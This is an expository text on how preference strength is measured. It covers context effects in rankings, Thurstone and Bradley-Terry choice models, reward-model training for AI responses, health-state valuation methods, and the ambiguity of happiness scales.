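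Stretching the ranges barely changed how people ranked these simple contracts. When pay varied widely, 47.3 per cent of people ranked the £2.20 contract above the £2.70 one, and when work varied widely, 48.1 per cent did. But when the researchers added two further kinds of task to every contract, the figures were 30.5 and 43.4 per cent. People cared more about pay when it varied widely, which is the opposite of what the apartment formula predicts. The same effect appeared with the simple contracts when people earned a bonus for finishing their ranking within 30 seconds. Bondi and colleagues think that people with too much to consider concentrate on whatever varies most.

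They had modelled the simple version on an earlier experiment in which people shifted by about ten percentage points in the other direction, and they can't fully explain the difference. The direction of the range effect depends on how complex the options are, and possibly on who takes part, so a standard formula can't correct a ranking for it.

### Sure sums among lotteries

A ranking can reveal what a lottery is worth to someone without her having to name a price. If she ranks it above a sure £6 but below a sure £7, it must be worth between £6 and £7 to her. Economists tried this in two experiments with students at the University of East Anglia, hoping these implied prices would match people's choices better than the prices people name.

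In the first experiment, each student ranked ten lotteries by preference and then inserted ten sure sums, from £2 to £12, into the ranking. She did the same with a second set of lotteries. To encourage honest answers, the experimenters might draw two items at random and give her whichever she had ranked higher. Two lotteries, I and J, appeared in both sets. Most of the other lotteries were better than these two in the first set and worse in the second.

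Lottery I had an average implied price of £5.80 in the first set and £8.64 in the second. For lottery J, the averages were £5.82 and £8.40. Of the 154 students, 121 valued lottery I more highly in the second set, 17 valued it less highly, and 16 valued it the same. Those 121 all ranked some sure sum above the lottery in one set and below it in the other, although both sets included both items. Changing the set therefore changed the order, whereas in the study of road injuries by Robinson and colleagues it changed only the scores.

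The range-frequency model suggests that this happens because people tend to spread the sure sums out among the lotteries. A student who alternated sums and lotteries, starting with £12, would put her second-best lottery between £10 and £9 and her eighth-best between £4 and £3. Lottery I ranked about second of the ten lotteries in the poor set and about eighth in the good set, so its implied price would differ by £6 between the sets, whereas the actual difference was nearly half that.

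This effect also interfered with the test the economists most wanted to run. The students had chosen between P bets and $ bets and named prices for them, with the usual reversals in all four pairs. When prices were inferred from the rankings instead, the asymmetry disappeared in only one pair. But the P bets and $ bets were ranked in separate sets, and a bet's inferred price depended on how it compared with the others in its set. For example, one P bet was the best of its kind in its set, while the $ bet paired with it was only the third best. When students named prices, 58 valued the $ bet at least as highly as the P bet, but only 33 did when they ranked.

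The second experiment, with 151 students, used four sets of lotteries. Each set contained three lotteries common to all four, plus either P bets or $ bets and either good or poor lotteries. This time the students ordered the lotteries and sure sums together, without ranking the lotteries first. The set had a weaker effect than before, and the largest average change in the price of a common lottery was £1.67.

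This design allowed comparisons between P bets and $ bets that had appeared alongside the same other lotteries. In these comparisons, the usual reversal made up fewer than 10 per cent of the answers, against an average of 28 per cent across earlier studies. Another comparison gave 47 of the usual reversals and 44 of the opposite kind, about what random error would produce. The other lotteries in the two sets in that comparison weren't all the same, but the three common to both had similar prices in each, so the effects of the sets had apparently cancelled out.

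The 47 and 44 come from the most favourable of several comparisons, and the students in the second experiment never named prices, so we don't know how often they would have reversed with the standard method. Still, Oliver (2006), in *Further evidence of preference reversals*, used life expectancy instead of money and also found that reversals were fewer and less systematic when values were inferred from rankings. Much of the conflict between choosing and pricing seems to arise because people price each lottery by itself. Ranking reduces this conflict, but it makes a lottery's price depend on the other lotteries it is ranked with.

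### Full rankings against paired choices

*Ranking Versus Choice in the Elicitation of Preferences* uses the same two experiments to show that a person's full ranking often disagrees with her choices between pairs, even if ranking brings values closer to choices.

One pair offered £9 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of £25. Another offered a 20 per cent chance of £9 or a 10 per cent chance of £25. The second pair cuts every chance in the first to a fifth, so the independence axiom requires a person to prefer the same prize in both. When students chose one option from each pair, many more switched from the sure £9 to the 10 per cent chance of £25 than switched the other way. This is the common ratio effect, a relative of Allais's problem, and it appeared in all seven cases across the two experiments. When the researchers inferred preferences from the students' full rankings instead, the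 effect was statistically significant in only one of the seven.

The paper suggests that people ignore small differences when they compare only two options. For example, a student might compare a 25 per cent chance of £6, a 20 per cent chance of £9 and a 15 per cent chance of a larger prize. She may ignore a difference of five percentage points, and so choose the second lottery over the first and the third over the second. But she notices the ten-point difference between the first and the third, so she chooses the first. These choices form a cycle, so she has to change at least one of them to produce a full ranking.

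Paired choices and full rankings both collect only order, yet they gave different orders for the same lotteries. Anyone who defends ranking therefore has to say which kind they mean. Full rankings obey the axioms better, which makes them seem more rational, but the format guarantees part of that consistency because a full ranking can't contain cycles.

### Orders that prices keep steady

Asking people to name prices sometimes gives a more stable order than asking them to choose. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* reports 22 studies of how the setup of a decision changes people's answers. One effect it tests is the attraction effect. In an example from *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood, Brown and colleagues, 2013), people choose between X and Y, and adding an option similar to X but slightly worse makes them more likely to choose X.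 Several attempts to reproduce this effect have failed, but where context did matter in the 22 studies, it generally affected people's prices less than their choices.

In one study, when people chose between two macarons now and three in a week, 43 per cent took the three. When both deliveries were about a year away, still a week apart, 88 per cent did. Among people who instead said what they would pay for each option, the share who valued the three macarons more highly rose only from 76 to 88 per cent. One explanation is that a question about money makes people think of usual prices, so they compare the options with many others that aren't on the list. Asking about money should therefore help only if the options differ in something that market prices reflect, such as quantity.

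These results limit what we can conclude from the bets, where pricing looked like the distorted answer. But an order can be stable because it follows market prices rather than the person's own preferences. In another study, almost everyone would pay more for six house cleanings than for three, whatever the delay, and six cleanings do cost more. Someone who wants her house clean tomorrow may choose the earlier option and still name a higher price for six cleanings in a month's time. The macaron study is also an imperfect test of stable preferences, because macarons today and macarons next year are different options, and a person may have good reasons to treat them differently.

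### Values learned in pairs

The effect of an item set can persist after the set changes. In *Human value learning and representation reflects rational adaptation to task demands*, Juechems, Altun and colleagues had people learn the market prices of antiques and model cars by sampling sale prices, two items at a time. The items in one pair averaged 250 and 280. Items averaging 300 and 320 were each paired with a more valuable item. Then, without warning, participants faced every possible pairing of the items.

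One group tended to prefer the item worth 280 to those worth 300 and 320. They had apparently learned that it was the better item in its pair and that the other two were the worse items in theirs. The other group had the same chance to learn the prices but slightly preferred the more valuable items. The only difference was that this second group had chosen between items from different pairs in an earlier round, with different items, and so had reason to expect such choices again.

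Only one attribute matters here, the market price, so a changing exchange rate between attributes can't explain the mistakes. Showing people both items at once is the usual remedy for comparing scores from different sets, but it doesn't help here because people relied on their memory of how each item compared with its old neighbour. Juechems and colleagues consider this reasonable, since someone who will only ever choose within fixed pairs needs to learn only which item is better. But a researcher who combines choices from separate sets into one order needs to know how items compare across sets, and people may not have learned that unless they knew in advance that they would have to make such comparisons.

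### Pairs that keep their order

Rank order is most stable when one option is at least as good as another in every respect and people see the two together. Only four of the 151 students in the second lottery experiment ever ranked a smaller sure sum above a larger one, though the students did change how they ranked lotteries against sure sums from one set to the next. In Bondi and colleagues' main experiment, about 85 per cent of people put the contract that was best on every count first and the one that was worst on every count last. The changes in order were between the two middle contracts, where better pay meant more work.

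Even when people have to make a trade-off, many pairs will keep their order. In the apartment example, the student would pay $5 to save a minute with one set of ranges and $30 with the other. If a closer apartment costs an extra $50 and saves 15 minutes, or about $3 a minute, she takes it with either set. If it costs an extra $200 and saves five minutes, or $40 a minute, she refuses it with either set. Two apartments change places only if the closer one costs between $5 and $30 for each minute saved, so a long ranking may be stable at the top and bottom but unreliable in the middle.

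A canteen can therefore expect Maria to rank a good cheap curry above a bad expensive one on any menu and in any question format. If it wants to know whether she would pay £2 more for curry than for soup, it should ask her to choose from the menu she will order from.

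## Can strength of preference be recovered from choices?

Even if Maria always ranks curry above soup, her ranking doesn't show how much more she likes it. Researchers have two main ways to infer strength of preference from choices. One is to measure how consistently people choose, since someone who picks curry over pizza only slightly more often than not probably prefers it only slightly. The other is to ask people to rank gambles over the items instead of the items themselves.

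### A hidden score plus noise

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out a way to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. He assumed that a specimen makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it. Call the impression s + e, where s is the specimen's usual position on a hidden scale and e is random noise with standard deviation σ. A judge who compares two specimens picks whichever impresses her more at that moment, so she picks the first if

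s₁ + e₁ > s₂ + e₂

If the noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, so does the difference between the two impressions. Its average is s₁ − s₂ and its standard deviation is √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂), where r is the correlation between the two noises. Let z be the number of standard deviations that corresponds to how often she picks the first specimen, which is 0 for 50 per cent, 0.61 for 73 per cent and 2.33 for 99 per cent. Then

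s₁ − s₂ = z · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

In the simplest version, the noises are independent and equally large, and the gap is 1.41·z·σ.

The Bradley-Terry model has the same structure but a different curve for the noise, the skewed "extreme value" distribution. The difference between two independent draws from that distribution follows a logistic curve, so the chance of choosing item 1 is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(u₁ − u₂))

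where u₁ and u₂ are the hidden scores. Solving for the gap gives

u₁ − u₂ = ln(p / (1 − p))

An item that wins 73 per cent of the time is therefore ahead by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1 unit, and one that wins 99 per cent of the time is ahead by ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6 units. The noise in each item has a standard deviation of π/√6, or 1.28 units, by a formula in the textbook chapter *The Multinomial Logit Model*. We can use this figure to compare the two models.

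| How often the favourite wins | Bradley-Terry gap | Same gap, in standard deviations of one item's noise | Thurstone's gap, in standard deviations of one item's noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 73% | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.71 | 1.81 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.58 | 3.29 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 5.39 | 4.37 |

In both models the gaps add up, so both can be tested. If Maria chooses curry over pizza 73 per cent of the time and pizza over soup 88 per cent of the time, the Bradley-Terry gaps are about 1 and 2. The gap between curry and soup should then be about 3, so she should choose curry 95 per cent of the time. Thurstone's model predicts 96 per cent. A very different figure would be evidence against both models. Distinguishing between them would take well over a thousand choices between curry and soup.

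The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to full rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. Maria first picks the best of all the lunches, then the best of those left, and so on. For three lunches with scores c, p and s, the chance that she ranks them curry, pizza, soup is

e^c / (e^c + e^p + e^s) × e^p / (e^p + e^s)

With scores of 3, 1 and 0, the probability of this ranking is 0.84 × 0.73, or 61.7 per cent. If she instead picks the worst remaining lunch each time, the probability is 62.1 per cent, so the direction of ranking matters slightly.

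### The unit is the noise

These models can identify gaps in utility only relative to the noise. Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2008) explain in *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* that researchers estimate a difference in utility divided by the standard deviation of the error. A difference of 2 with noise of 1 produces the same choices as a difference of 20 with noise of 10. The zero point is arbitrary too, so if the models are right, choices yield an interval scale.

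The unit also varies between people. Suppose Maria chooses curry over soup 90 per cent of the time and a colleague does so 73 per cent of the time. Their gaps are 2.2 and 1. The colleague may have a weaker preference for curry over soup, or may have an equally strong one and pay less attention to the questions.

Comparisons between methods have the same problem. Chuang, Kind and colleagues (2008), in *Investigating the Impact of Prior Ranking on VAS Ratings*, had 205 students both rank and rate 16 descriptions of health. A model of this kind gave larger effects for mobility, pain and anxiety when fitted to the students' rankings than when fitted to orders derived from their ratings. This may be because the students ranked more consistently than they rated, not because they cared more about pain when ranking.

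### What we have to assume about the noise

Even these relative gaps depend on assumptions about the noise, including the shape of its distribution. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer point out in *Time Will Tell* (2021) that without assumptions about that distribution, choices don't reveal preferences at all. Suppose that on six days out of ten Maria finds curry slightly better than pizza, by 1 point, and on the other four she finds it much worse, by 3 points. She chooses curry 60 per cent of the time, but on average it is worth 0.6 points less to her than pizza (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3). Thurstone's model and Bradley-Terry would both put curry ahead, because both assume that the difference between two items' noises is symmetric.

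Thurstone thought researchers could test the curve's shape, because only one shape would give consistent gaps across all the pairs. But he had no such proof for the normal curve, and called his scale "at best an artificial construct". A good fit doesn't show that a scale exists. In the documentation for a program that fits Thurstone's model, Revelle generates 100 random orders and finds that the model fits them almost perfectly. In random orders, each item beats every other item about half the time, so the program makes every gap close to zero and predicts the proportions correctly.

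The models also usually assume that every item has equally large noise. In another paper from 1927, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagined several hundred judges comparing three specimens of handwriting, A, B and C. The judges agree most closely about A. Their impressions of B vary one and a half times as much, and their impressions of C one and a half times as much again. If B is 1 point better than A and C is 1.5 points better than B, then

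- B beats A 71 per cent of the time, because 1/√(1² + 1.5²) = 0.55;
- C beats B 71 per cent of the time, because 1.5/√(1.5² + 2.25²) = 0.55.

If we assumed equal noise, we would conclude that the two steps were the same size, although one is 50% larger than the other. Thurstone thought equal noise was a safe assumption for metal weights that looked alike, but not for essays. It is probably not safe for lunches either, if Maria has eaten some of them a hundred times and never tried others. We can instead estimate each item's noise, but this requires many answers to every pair. If the correlation r is the same for every pair, five items give ten equations with nine unknowns.

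Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce also assume independence from irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds of choosing one item over another don't depend on what else is available. Suppose Maria chooses equally often between curry and tomato soup, and the canteen then adds a second tomato soup that differs only in its bowl. She will probably still choose curry half the time and split the other half between the soups. But both models predict that she will choose each of the three a third of the time, because the odds between curry and the first soup should stay even, and so should the odds between the two soups. A researcher who saw only her choices from the longer menu would find that she chose curry twice as often as each soup and infer a gap of ln(2), or 0.69, but would infer no gap from her choices on the shorter menu.

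The manual for the statistics program Stata traces this property to the assumption that the noise in each option is independent. The noise in the two soups isn't independent, since a cold day makes both more appealing. The reversals caused by adding lotteries or apartments to a set also violate the property, and they can occur even when no two options are nearly identical.

### High stakes and easy choices

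Suppose Maria takes the smaller amount by mistake 1 per cent of the time, whether she is choosing between £10 and £9 or between £10,000 and £9. The Bradley-Terry gap is 4.6 in both cases, although she would care far more about losing the £10,000. The model estimates strength of preference from how often people make mistakes, which need not depend on the stakes.

If people really confuse neighbouring items, as they do with similar shades of grey, a researcher can insert intermediate items and add up the small gaps to measure a large one. This fails with sums of money. If £10 beats £9 and £11 beats £10 by 4.6 each in log-odds, £11 should beat £9 by 9.2, which implies one mistake in about 10,000 choices. But Maria will still press the wrong button once in a hundred. The estimated distance between £9 and £10,000 would therefore depend on how many sums the researcher had put in between.

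Estimates for one-sided pairs are also unstable. An item that wins 98 of 100 choices is ahead by 3.9, one that wins 99 is ahead by 4.6, and one that wins all 100 has an infinite lead. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, derive a bound on the error in estimated gaps that grows without limit as the probability of choosing one item approaches 0 or 1. They conclude that comparisons should be between items fairly close in value.

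### One answer per pair

Reward models score an AI system's responses. AI developers use the Bradley-Terry model to train them on people's choices between pairs of responses. Sun and colleagues note that each response typically appears in only one comparison, whereas chatbot rankings use many comparisons per chatbot. In one public comparison of 130 chatbots, people made more than 1.7 million choices, so each chatbot took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average, which is plenty for estimating how often one beats another.

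If each pair is judged only once, the data show which response was preferred but not how often people would prefer it. If every response had a separate score, unrelated to the others, the model would fit best by putting each winner infinitely far ahead of its loser. Developers avoid this by making the score depend on features of the response, so that similar responses get similar scores. If people choose the more polite of two responses in 73 per cent of a thousand different pairs, the reward model can learn that politeness adds about 1 unit to the score, and apply this to a pair that nobody has judged.

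The estimated strength of a preference in any one pair comes from developers' assumptions about which pairs are alike, and it combines the choices of many people. Developers who also ask people how strongly they prefer one response to the other can check the estimates against those answers.

### Health values from rankings

Health economists have tested whether gaps inferred from rankings match values obtained by another method. *Reconsidering the use of rankings in the valuation of health states* (Salomon, 2003) used a British survey of 3,395 people. Each person ranked 13 of 42 descriptions of health, along with death and unconsciousness. Each description gave one of three levels of difficulty for mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. Later in the interview, people valued the same descriptions by time trade-off, stating how many years in full health would be as good as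 ten years in a given state. An answer of six years gives the state a value of 0.6.

The survey's designers had included the ranking mainly as a warm-up. Salomon fitted a Plackett-Luce model to the rankings, with each state's score depending on its levels of difficulty, and compared the results with the average trade-off values. The intraclass correlation was 0.97, where 1 means identical values, compared with 0.99 for a model fitted to the trade-off values themselves.

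However, Salomon needed the trade-offs to set the scale. He set full health to 1 and the worst state to its average trade-off value, −0.54 (negative values mean worse than death). When he instead set the worst state or death to 0, without using the trade-offs, the agreement fell to between 0.57 and 0.60. The ordinary correlation, which ignores the zero and the unit, was 0.98 in every case. The rankings therefore recovered the relative spacing of the states well, though not perfectly. For example, a state with extreme pain but no other problem was worth 0.20 by trade-off and 0.46 by ranking.

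Craig, Busschbach and Salomon, in *Keep it simple*, repeated the comparison with data from 11,483 people in eight countries. The correlations between ranking and trade-off values ranged from 0.88 to 0.99, but the rankings exaggerated the harm of mild problems. In Britain, some difficulty with usual activities lowered a health state's value by 0.35 by ranking and 0.13 by trade-off, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. Almost everyone ranks full health above a mild problem, and in the model such strong agreement implies a large difference in value, even if the problem hardly matters to anyone. Craig and colleagues also tested independence from irrelevant alternatives by removing one state from each person's ranking. They rejected it in four countries, though they think small samples may explain the result.

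### Why agreement on average isn't measurement of a person

Suppose 73 people out of 100 always choose curry over pizza and the other 27 always choose pizza. The Bradley-Terry model gives curry a lead of 1 unit, just as it would if all 100 people slightly preferred curry and chose it 73 per cent of the time. In the first case, the lead reflects only how far people disagree, not how strongly any of them feels. Thurstone recognised this difficulty and regarded applying his law to a group as an extra assumption, safe only if the group isn't "split in some curious way with prejudices" about the items.

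In Salomon's data, most of the noise may likewise come from differences between people. Nearly everybody considers a state with problems in several areas worse than a mild one, so the average loss and the agreement about order tend to rise together. This would produce a close match between average values even if no individual's ranking contained any information about strength of preference. Salomon himself says that one person's ranking doesn't indicate strength. Predictions of individuals' trade-off values had a typical error of about 0.50 with either model, which is half the distance between full health and death. But people's rankings were more repeatable than their trade-offs. Among 211 people interviewed again about ten weeks later, the average agreement between first and second answers was 0.90 for rankings and 0.74 for trade-offs.

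Flynn and colleagues argue that when a ranking includes death, the values it produces will match values from trade-offs only by chance. Some people never rank any state below death because they think life is always worth living. For them, the model implies an infinite gap between death and every other state. A time trade-off can still produce finite values for these people, because someone who would always choose to live may give up some years for better health.

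Flynn and colleagues showed how much estimated values can depend on the mix of people surveyed. They used data from 282 people aged 65 or over, each of whom had compared 16 descriptions of quality of life with death. Only 26 per cent judged any of them worse than death, and at least 14 per cent volunteered that life is always worth living. The researchers then resampled the data to vary the share of people who had judged some description worse than death, leaving each person's preferences unchanged. As that share rose from 10 to 75 per cent, the estimated value of the worst description fell from 0.26 to −0.13.

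In *Confronting Potential Pitfalls in Ordinal Approaches to Health-State Valuation*, Hogan and Salomon (2009) simulated the effect of such problems on a model that combines paired comparisons with trade-offs. The model's values were off by an average of 6 per cent when its assumptions held, and by 10 per cent when the noise was larger for middling health states. But the error rose to 25 per cent when simulated respondents answered 15 per cent of the comparisons at random because they couldn't detect a difference, and to 23 per cent when a fifth of respondents refused to trade any length of life for better health.

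### Ranking gambles

Consistent answers can also reveal more than the order of the items. Suppose Maria ranks ten cards by preference. Nine offer curry with a probability of 10, 20, 30 per cent and so on up to 90 per cent, and soup otherwise. The tenth offers pizza for certain. She places pizza between the gambles with a 70 and an 80 per cent chance of curry. If soup has a utility of 0 and curry a utility of 1, each gamble's expected utility equals its chance of curry, so pizza has a utility between 0.7 and 0.8.

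Maria's ranking narrows the range for pizza's utility, even though she has given no numbers and made no mistakes. If she had ranked only the three lunches, that utility could have been anywhere between 0 and 1. Adding cards at 71, 72 and 73 per cent would narrow the range further, and by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, ranking all possible gambles would fix the utility exactly. The standard gamble is a way to find the same point by asking about one probability at a time. So whether a ranking contains cardinal information depends on what people rank.

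This utility is inferred from Maria's choices over gambles, so it reflects her dislike of uncertainty as well as how much she likes pizza. It is valid only if her choices satisfy the axioms of expected utility.

A real experiment can include only a limited number of gambles. In *Recovering utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) argue that a researcher must be able to recover a utility from finitely many choices, not just identify it in principle. They give conditions that make this possible, even if people sometimes make errors. A central requirement is that the options pay money, so that we know in advance that more is better.

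Inconsistent choices among gambles can reveal still more. Suppose Maria's utility for pizza varies from day to day, but each day she chooses the gamble with the higher expected utility. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) restates a proof that only one distribution of utilities fits the frequencies of her choices, once we set the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. Thurstone's model has to assume the shape of this variation, but here we can infer it from her choices, provided she never chooses a gamble by mistake.

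The proof also assumes that people's preferences follow expected utility. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) finds that, for gambles with three prizes, different distributions of preferences can produce the same choices if this assumption fails. More restricted alternatives to expected utility avoid this ambiguity. The 2026 paper proves that the distribution is still unique for people who are averse to disappointment, meaning they give extra weight to outcomes they value less than the gamble as a whole.

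### Ranking the gaps themselves

People can also rank their preferences by strength. Franz Alt showed that such rankings can yield a utility that measures strength of preference, but the rankings depend on people's reports of their own feelings.

How long people take to choose might substitute for such reports, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. If Maria finds curry slightly better on six days and much worse on four, she should hesitate before choosing curry and choose pizza quickly. A researcher who saw her response times would then have reason not to conclude that she prefers curry just because she chose it 60 per cent of the time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if response times satisfy a certain condition, choices reveal preferences however the noise is distributed. If the noise is symmetric, response times can even reveal which of two options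 a person prefers when she has never compared them.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, applied the idea to reward models. Some people read faster than others, so the method compares response times only within a group of similar comparisons, such as those made by the same person. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and fits a Plackett-Luce model to that order. The items in the model are now the comparisons, and their scores are the gaps between the chosen and rejected responses. If someone makes one choice quickly and another slowly, with gaps g₁ and g₂, the probability of that order is

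e^g₁ / (e^g₁ + e^g₂ + 1) × e^g₂ / (e^g₂ + 1)

Each 1 represents a dummy comparison with a gap of zero, which always comes last. Including it pushes the other gaps above zero, so that the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one. With one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to e^g / (e^g + 1), the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

In simulations where faster choices reflected larger gaps in preference, the method needed only 61 to 83 per cent as much data as Bradley-Terry to predict choices equally well, and it estimated the gaps more accurately. Shuffling the response times made it worse, so the improvement came from the times themselves.

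Kaufmann and colleagues then tried it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people chose between AI responses, with four people judging each pair. Real response times didn't help. The researchers suggest this may be because people also had to rate the strength of each preference and explain it, which took time unrelated to how hard the choice was. Ranking comparisons by stated strength ("slight" or "clear") raised scores on a separate test of reward models by 0.6 percentage points over Bradley-Terry, a difference that could easily be chance.

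The best signal was how many of the four people agreed, and using it raised scores by 3 points. Like Thurstone's method, it treats disagreement between people as a sign of a small gap, so it requires several answers for every pair. It also has the problem of the 73 people who always choose curry, because a pair that splits opinion may be one that everyone feels strongly about. The higher scores show that the reward model got better at predicting which response people prefer. But Kaufmann and colleagues could check the sizes of the gaps only in simulations, because nobody knows the true utilities of real responses.

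## Do ratings, gambles and trade-offs yield one scale?

Researchers can't directly observe what something is worth to Maria, but they can measure it in two ways and compare the results. If a cardinal utility lies behind her answers, the two methods should agree, or a fixed formula should convert one set of numbers into the other, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Health economists have tested this most, because health services use such numbers to decide which treatments to pay for. They calculate a treatment's quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) by multiplying the years of life it provides by a weight for the quality of health in those years, where 1 is full health and 0 is death.

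### One health state, three weights

*An Experimental Test of a Theoretical Foundation for Rating-scale Valuations* (Bleichrodt and Johannesson, 1997) describes a health state, B, typical of back pain or rheumatism. Someone in state B can do all her work with some difficulty and can wash and dress normally. She can't take part in certain leisure activities, and she often has light to moderate pain. Suppose Maria values this state by three methods.

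On a visual analogue scale from 0 (immediate death) to 100 (full health), she marks 65, so the weight is 0.65.

In a time trade-off, she says that 24 years in full health would be as good as 30 years in state B, so the weight is 24/30, or 0.80.

In a standard gamble, she chooses between 30 years in state B and a treatment that gives her 30 years in full health with probability p and otherwise kills her at once. She is indifferent when p is 0.87, so the weight of state B is 0.87.

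Maria's answers are invented, but gambles do usually give the highest weights and ratings the lowest. The difference can affect whether a treatment gets funded. Curing state B for ten years gains 3.5 QALYs by Maria's rating, 2 by her trade-off and 1.3 by her gamble. If the cure costs £26,000, the cost per QALY is about £7,400, £13,000 and £20,000 respectively.

The three weights could differ and still come from one stable set of preferences, as long as a stable rule connects them. A dislike of risk raises the gamble weight, as it did when Maria valued pizza. Someone who cares less about the distant future will readily give up the last years of her life, which lowers her trade-off weight.

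### Looking for a conversion

Researchers who use ratings generally assume that they measure utility in the sense of strength of preference. The difference between two states' ratings should then show how strongly a person prefers one to the other. Only the zero and unit of such a utility are arbitrary, so once death is set at 0 and full health at 1, a state should get the same rating whatever other states are on the list.

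The health economist George Torrance proposed a formula for converting a rating R into a gamble weight G:

1 − G = (1 − R)^β

If β is 1, the two are equal. If β is 2, Maria's rating of 0.65 becomes 1 − 0.35², or 0.88. If we interpret β as a measure of how much people dislike risk, it shouldn't depend on which health state they are judging.

Bleichrodt and Johannesson tested both ideas with 172 students in Stockholm and Rotterdam. Each student ranked six health states and then rated them. Four states, including B, were the same for everyone. The remaining two were both worse than B for one group, while the other group got one state better than B and one slightly worse.

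State B's rating averaged 0.62 in the first group and 0.71 in the second. The other three shared states held the same rank in both lists, and their average ratings differed between the groups by about 0.01 at most. The range-frequency model predicts this pattern, since death and full health fixed the range for everyone and only B's rank changed. An earlier study by Kaplan and Ernst found no significant effect of this kind, but it had only 17 people in each group and would have missed a shift of this size about half the time.

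The groups' average gamble weights for state B were about 0.87 and 0.85, which is not a significant difference, so it is unlikely that one group simply had a higher opinion of B.

Torrance's formula did poorly too. In the group with two worse states, the best estimate of β was 1.59 for 30 years in state B and 2.28 for 30 years in a more severe state. A rating of 0.65 would become 0.81 with the first estimate and 0.91 with the second. In the other group, the two estimates were close (2.34 and 2.47), and the test didn't reject the formula. So a conversion that seems to work with one list of states may fail with another.

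Robinson and colleagues found no stable conversion for the road injuries they studied, even after correcting the ratings for the effect of the list.

The set of states being rated matters more than some other features of the task. *Testing the interval-level measurement property of multi-item visual analogue scales* compared sets of states and also varied the design of the scale. Changing the label at the bottom had no detectable effect. In another test, 100 people placed the same states on scales with and without end labels and markings, and removing all of these had no detectable effect either. People seem to have used the other states as their guide to the scale.

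Ratings and trade-offs sometimes disagree even about order. Robinson, Dolan and Williams, in *Valuing health states using VAS and TTO*, interviewed 43 people who had done both tasks in a national survey. Some had rated a state above death on the line but valued it below death in the trade-off, so no increasing formula can convert their ratings into their trade-off values.

Many of these people hadn't meant by their rating that they would choose ten years in that state over immediate death. They had often ignored how long the state would last. Others rated a state below full health but wouldn't give up any time to avoid it, because they still found it tolerable. For them, a range of mild problems would all get a trade-off weight of 1, and only their ratings would show any difference.

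### In defence of the visual analogue scale

Parkin and Devlin reply to economists who reject ratings for such decisions, commonly because a person marking a line doesn't choose between anything and so reveals no preference. Parkin and Devlin point out that nobody in a standard gamble survey risks death either, and that both methods record what people say. Someone who rates several states together also has to make trade-offs, such as deciding whether moderate pain is worse than some difficulty with everyday activities.

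Another objection is that ratings ignore risk, which medical decisions usually involve. In Parkin and Devlin's example, a person with some trouble walking rates her health at 0.90. A treatment has a 90 per cent chance of curing her and a 10 per cent chance of leaving her unable to wash, dress or carry on her usual activities, a state she rates at 0.02. The treatment's expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.902, slightly above her rating for her present health. Many people would still refuse it, so her ratings are a poor guide to what she would choose.

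However, a health service deciding whether to offer the treatment to 1,000 people can expect about 900 cures and 100 very bad results, so it faces little uncertainty about the total. Parkin and Devlin argue that an individual's dislike of risk may then be irrelevant. The service might still refuse to harm 100 people so badly for 900 mild improvements, but that would be a judgement about fairness, which patients' attitudes to their own risks don't measure.

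They also argue that QALYs never depended on a theory of utility. Economists were adjusting life expectancy for quality by 1968, and under a 1971 proposal, health policymakers would set the weights. The link with expected utility became influential only after 1977.

Gambles also give distorted results. The method assumes that people take probabilities at face value, but there is plenty of evidence that they don't. If someone treats a 90 per cent chance of success as 80 per cent, a state worth 0.80 to her will get a gamble weight of 0.90. The wording also matters, because in a rating exercise people may consider being dead, while in a gamble they consider dying, which they may fear for other reasons. A gap between ratings and gambles therefore doesn't reveal which method is wrong.

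Parkin and Devlin favour correcting ratings for the effect of which states are listed and for people's reluctance to use the ends of the scale. They think the corrected average ratings can be converted into average gamble weights, even though the conversion fails for individuals. That may be enough for a health service that needs one set of weights for a population, but it doesn't establish that either method measures a utility. The point that gambles are distorted too also supports the view that neither does.

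### Renumbering happiness

Governments and researchers also average people's ratings of their happiness, usually without checking them against gambles or trade-offs. Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that such averages can't show which of two groups is happier without strong assumptions.

In many surveys, people say whether they are "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy". Bond and Lang treat happiness as continuous, so each answer covers a range. They put the border between the lower two answers at 0 and the border between the upper two at 1. If happiness follows a normal curve in each group, the shares of that group giving each answer determine the curve's mean and standard deviation.

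One of their examples is Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that gave randomly chosen families in poor areas a housing voucher to use in areas with less poverty. The table compares families who moved with similar families in the control group.

| | Control group | Families who moved |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 24.2% | 26.2% |
| Pretty happy | 47.0% | 56.4% |
| Not too happy | 28.8% | 17.4% |
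| Mean of fitted curve | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation of fitted curve | 0.79 | 0.63 |

The families who moved have the higher mean, but the control group's curve is wider, so its happiest members are happier than the happiest movers. We can exploit this by replacing each level of happiness h with e^(ch), where c is positive. This keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. A group's mean becomes

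e^(cμ + c²σ²/2)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its original curve. Because σ now raises the mean, a large enough c puts the wider group ahead. Bond and Lang calculate that this happens here once c passes 1.33. At that value, each unit of the old scale is worth 3.8 times as much as the unit below it.

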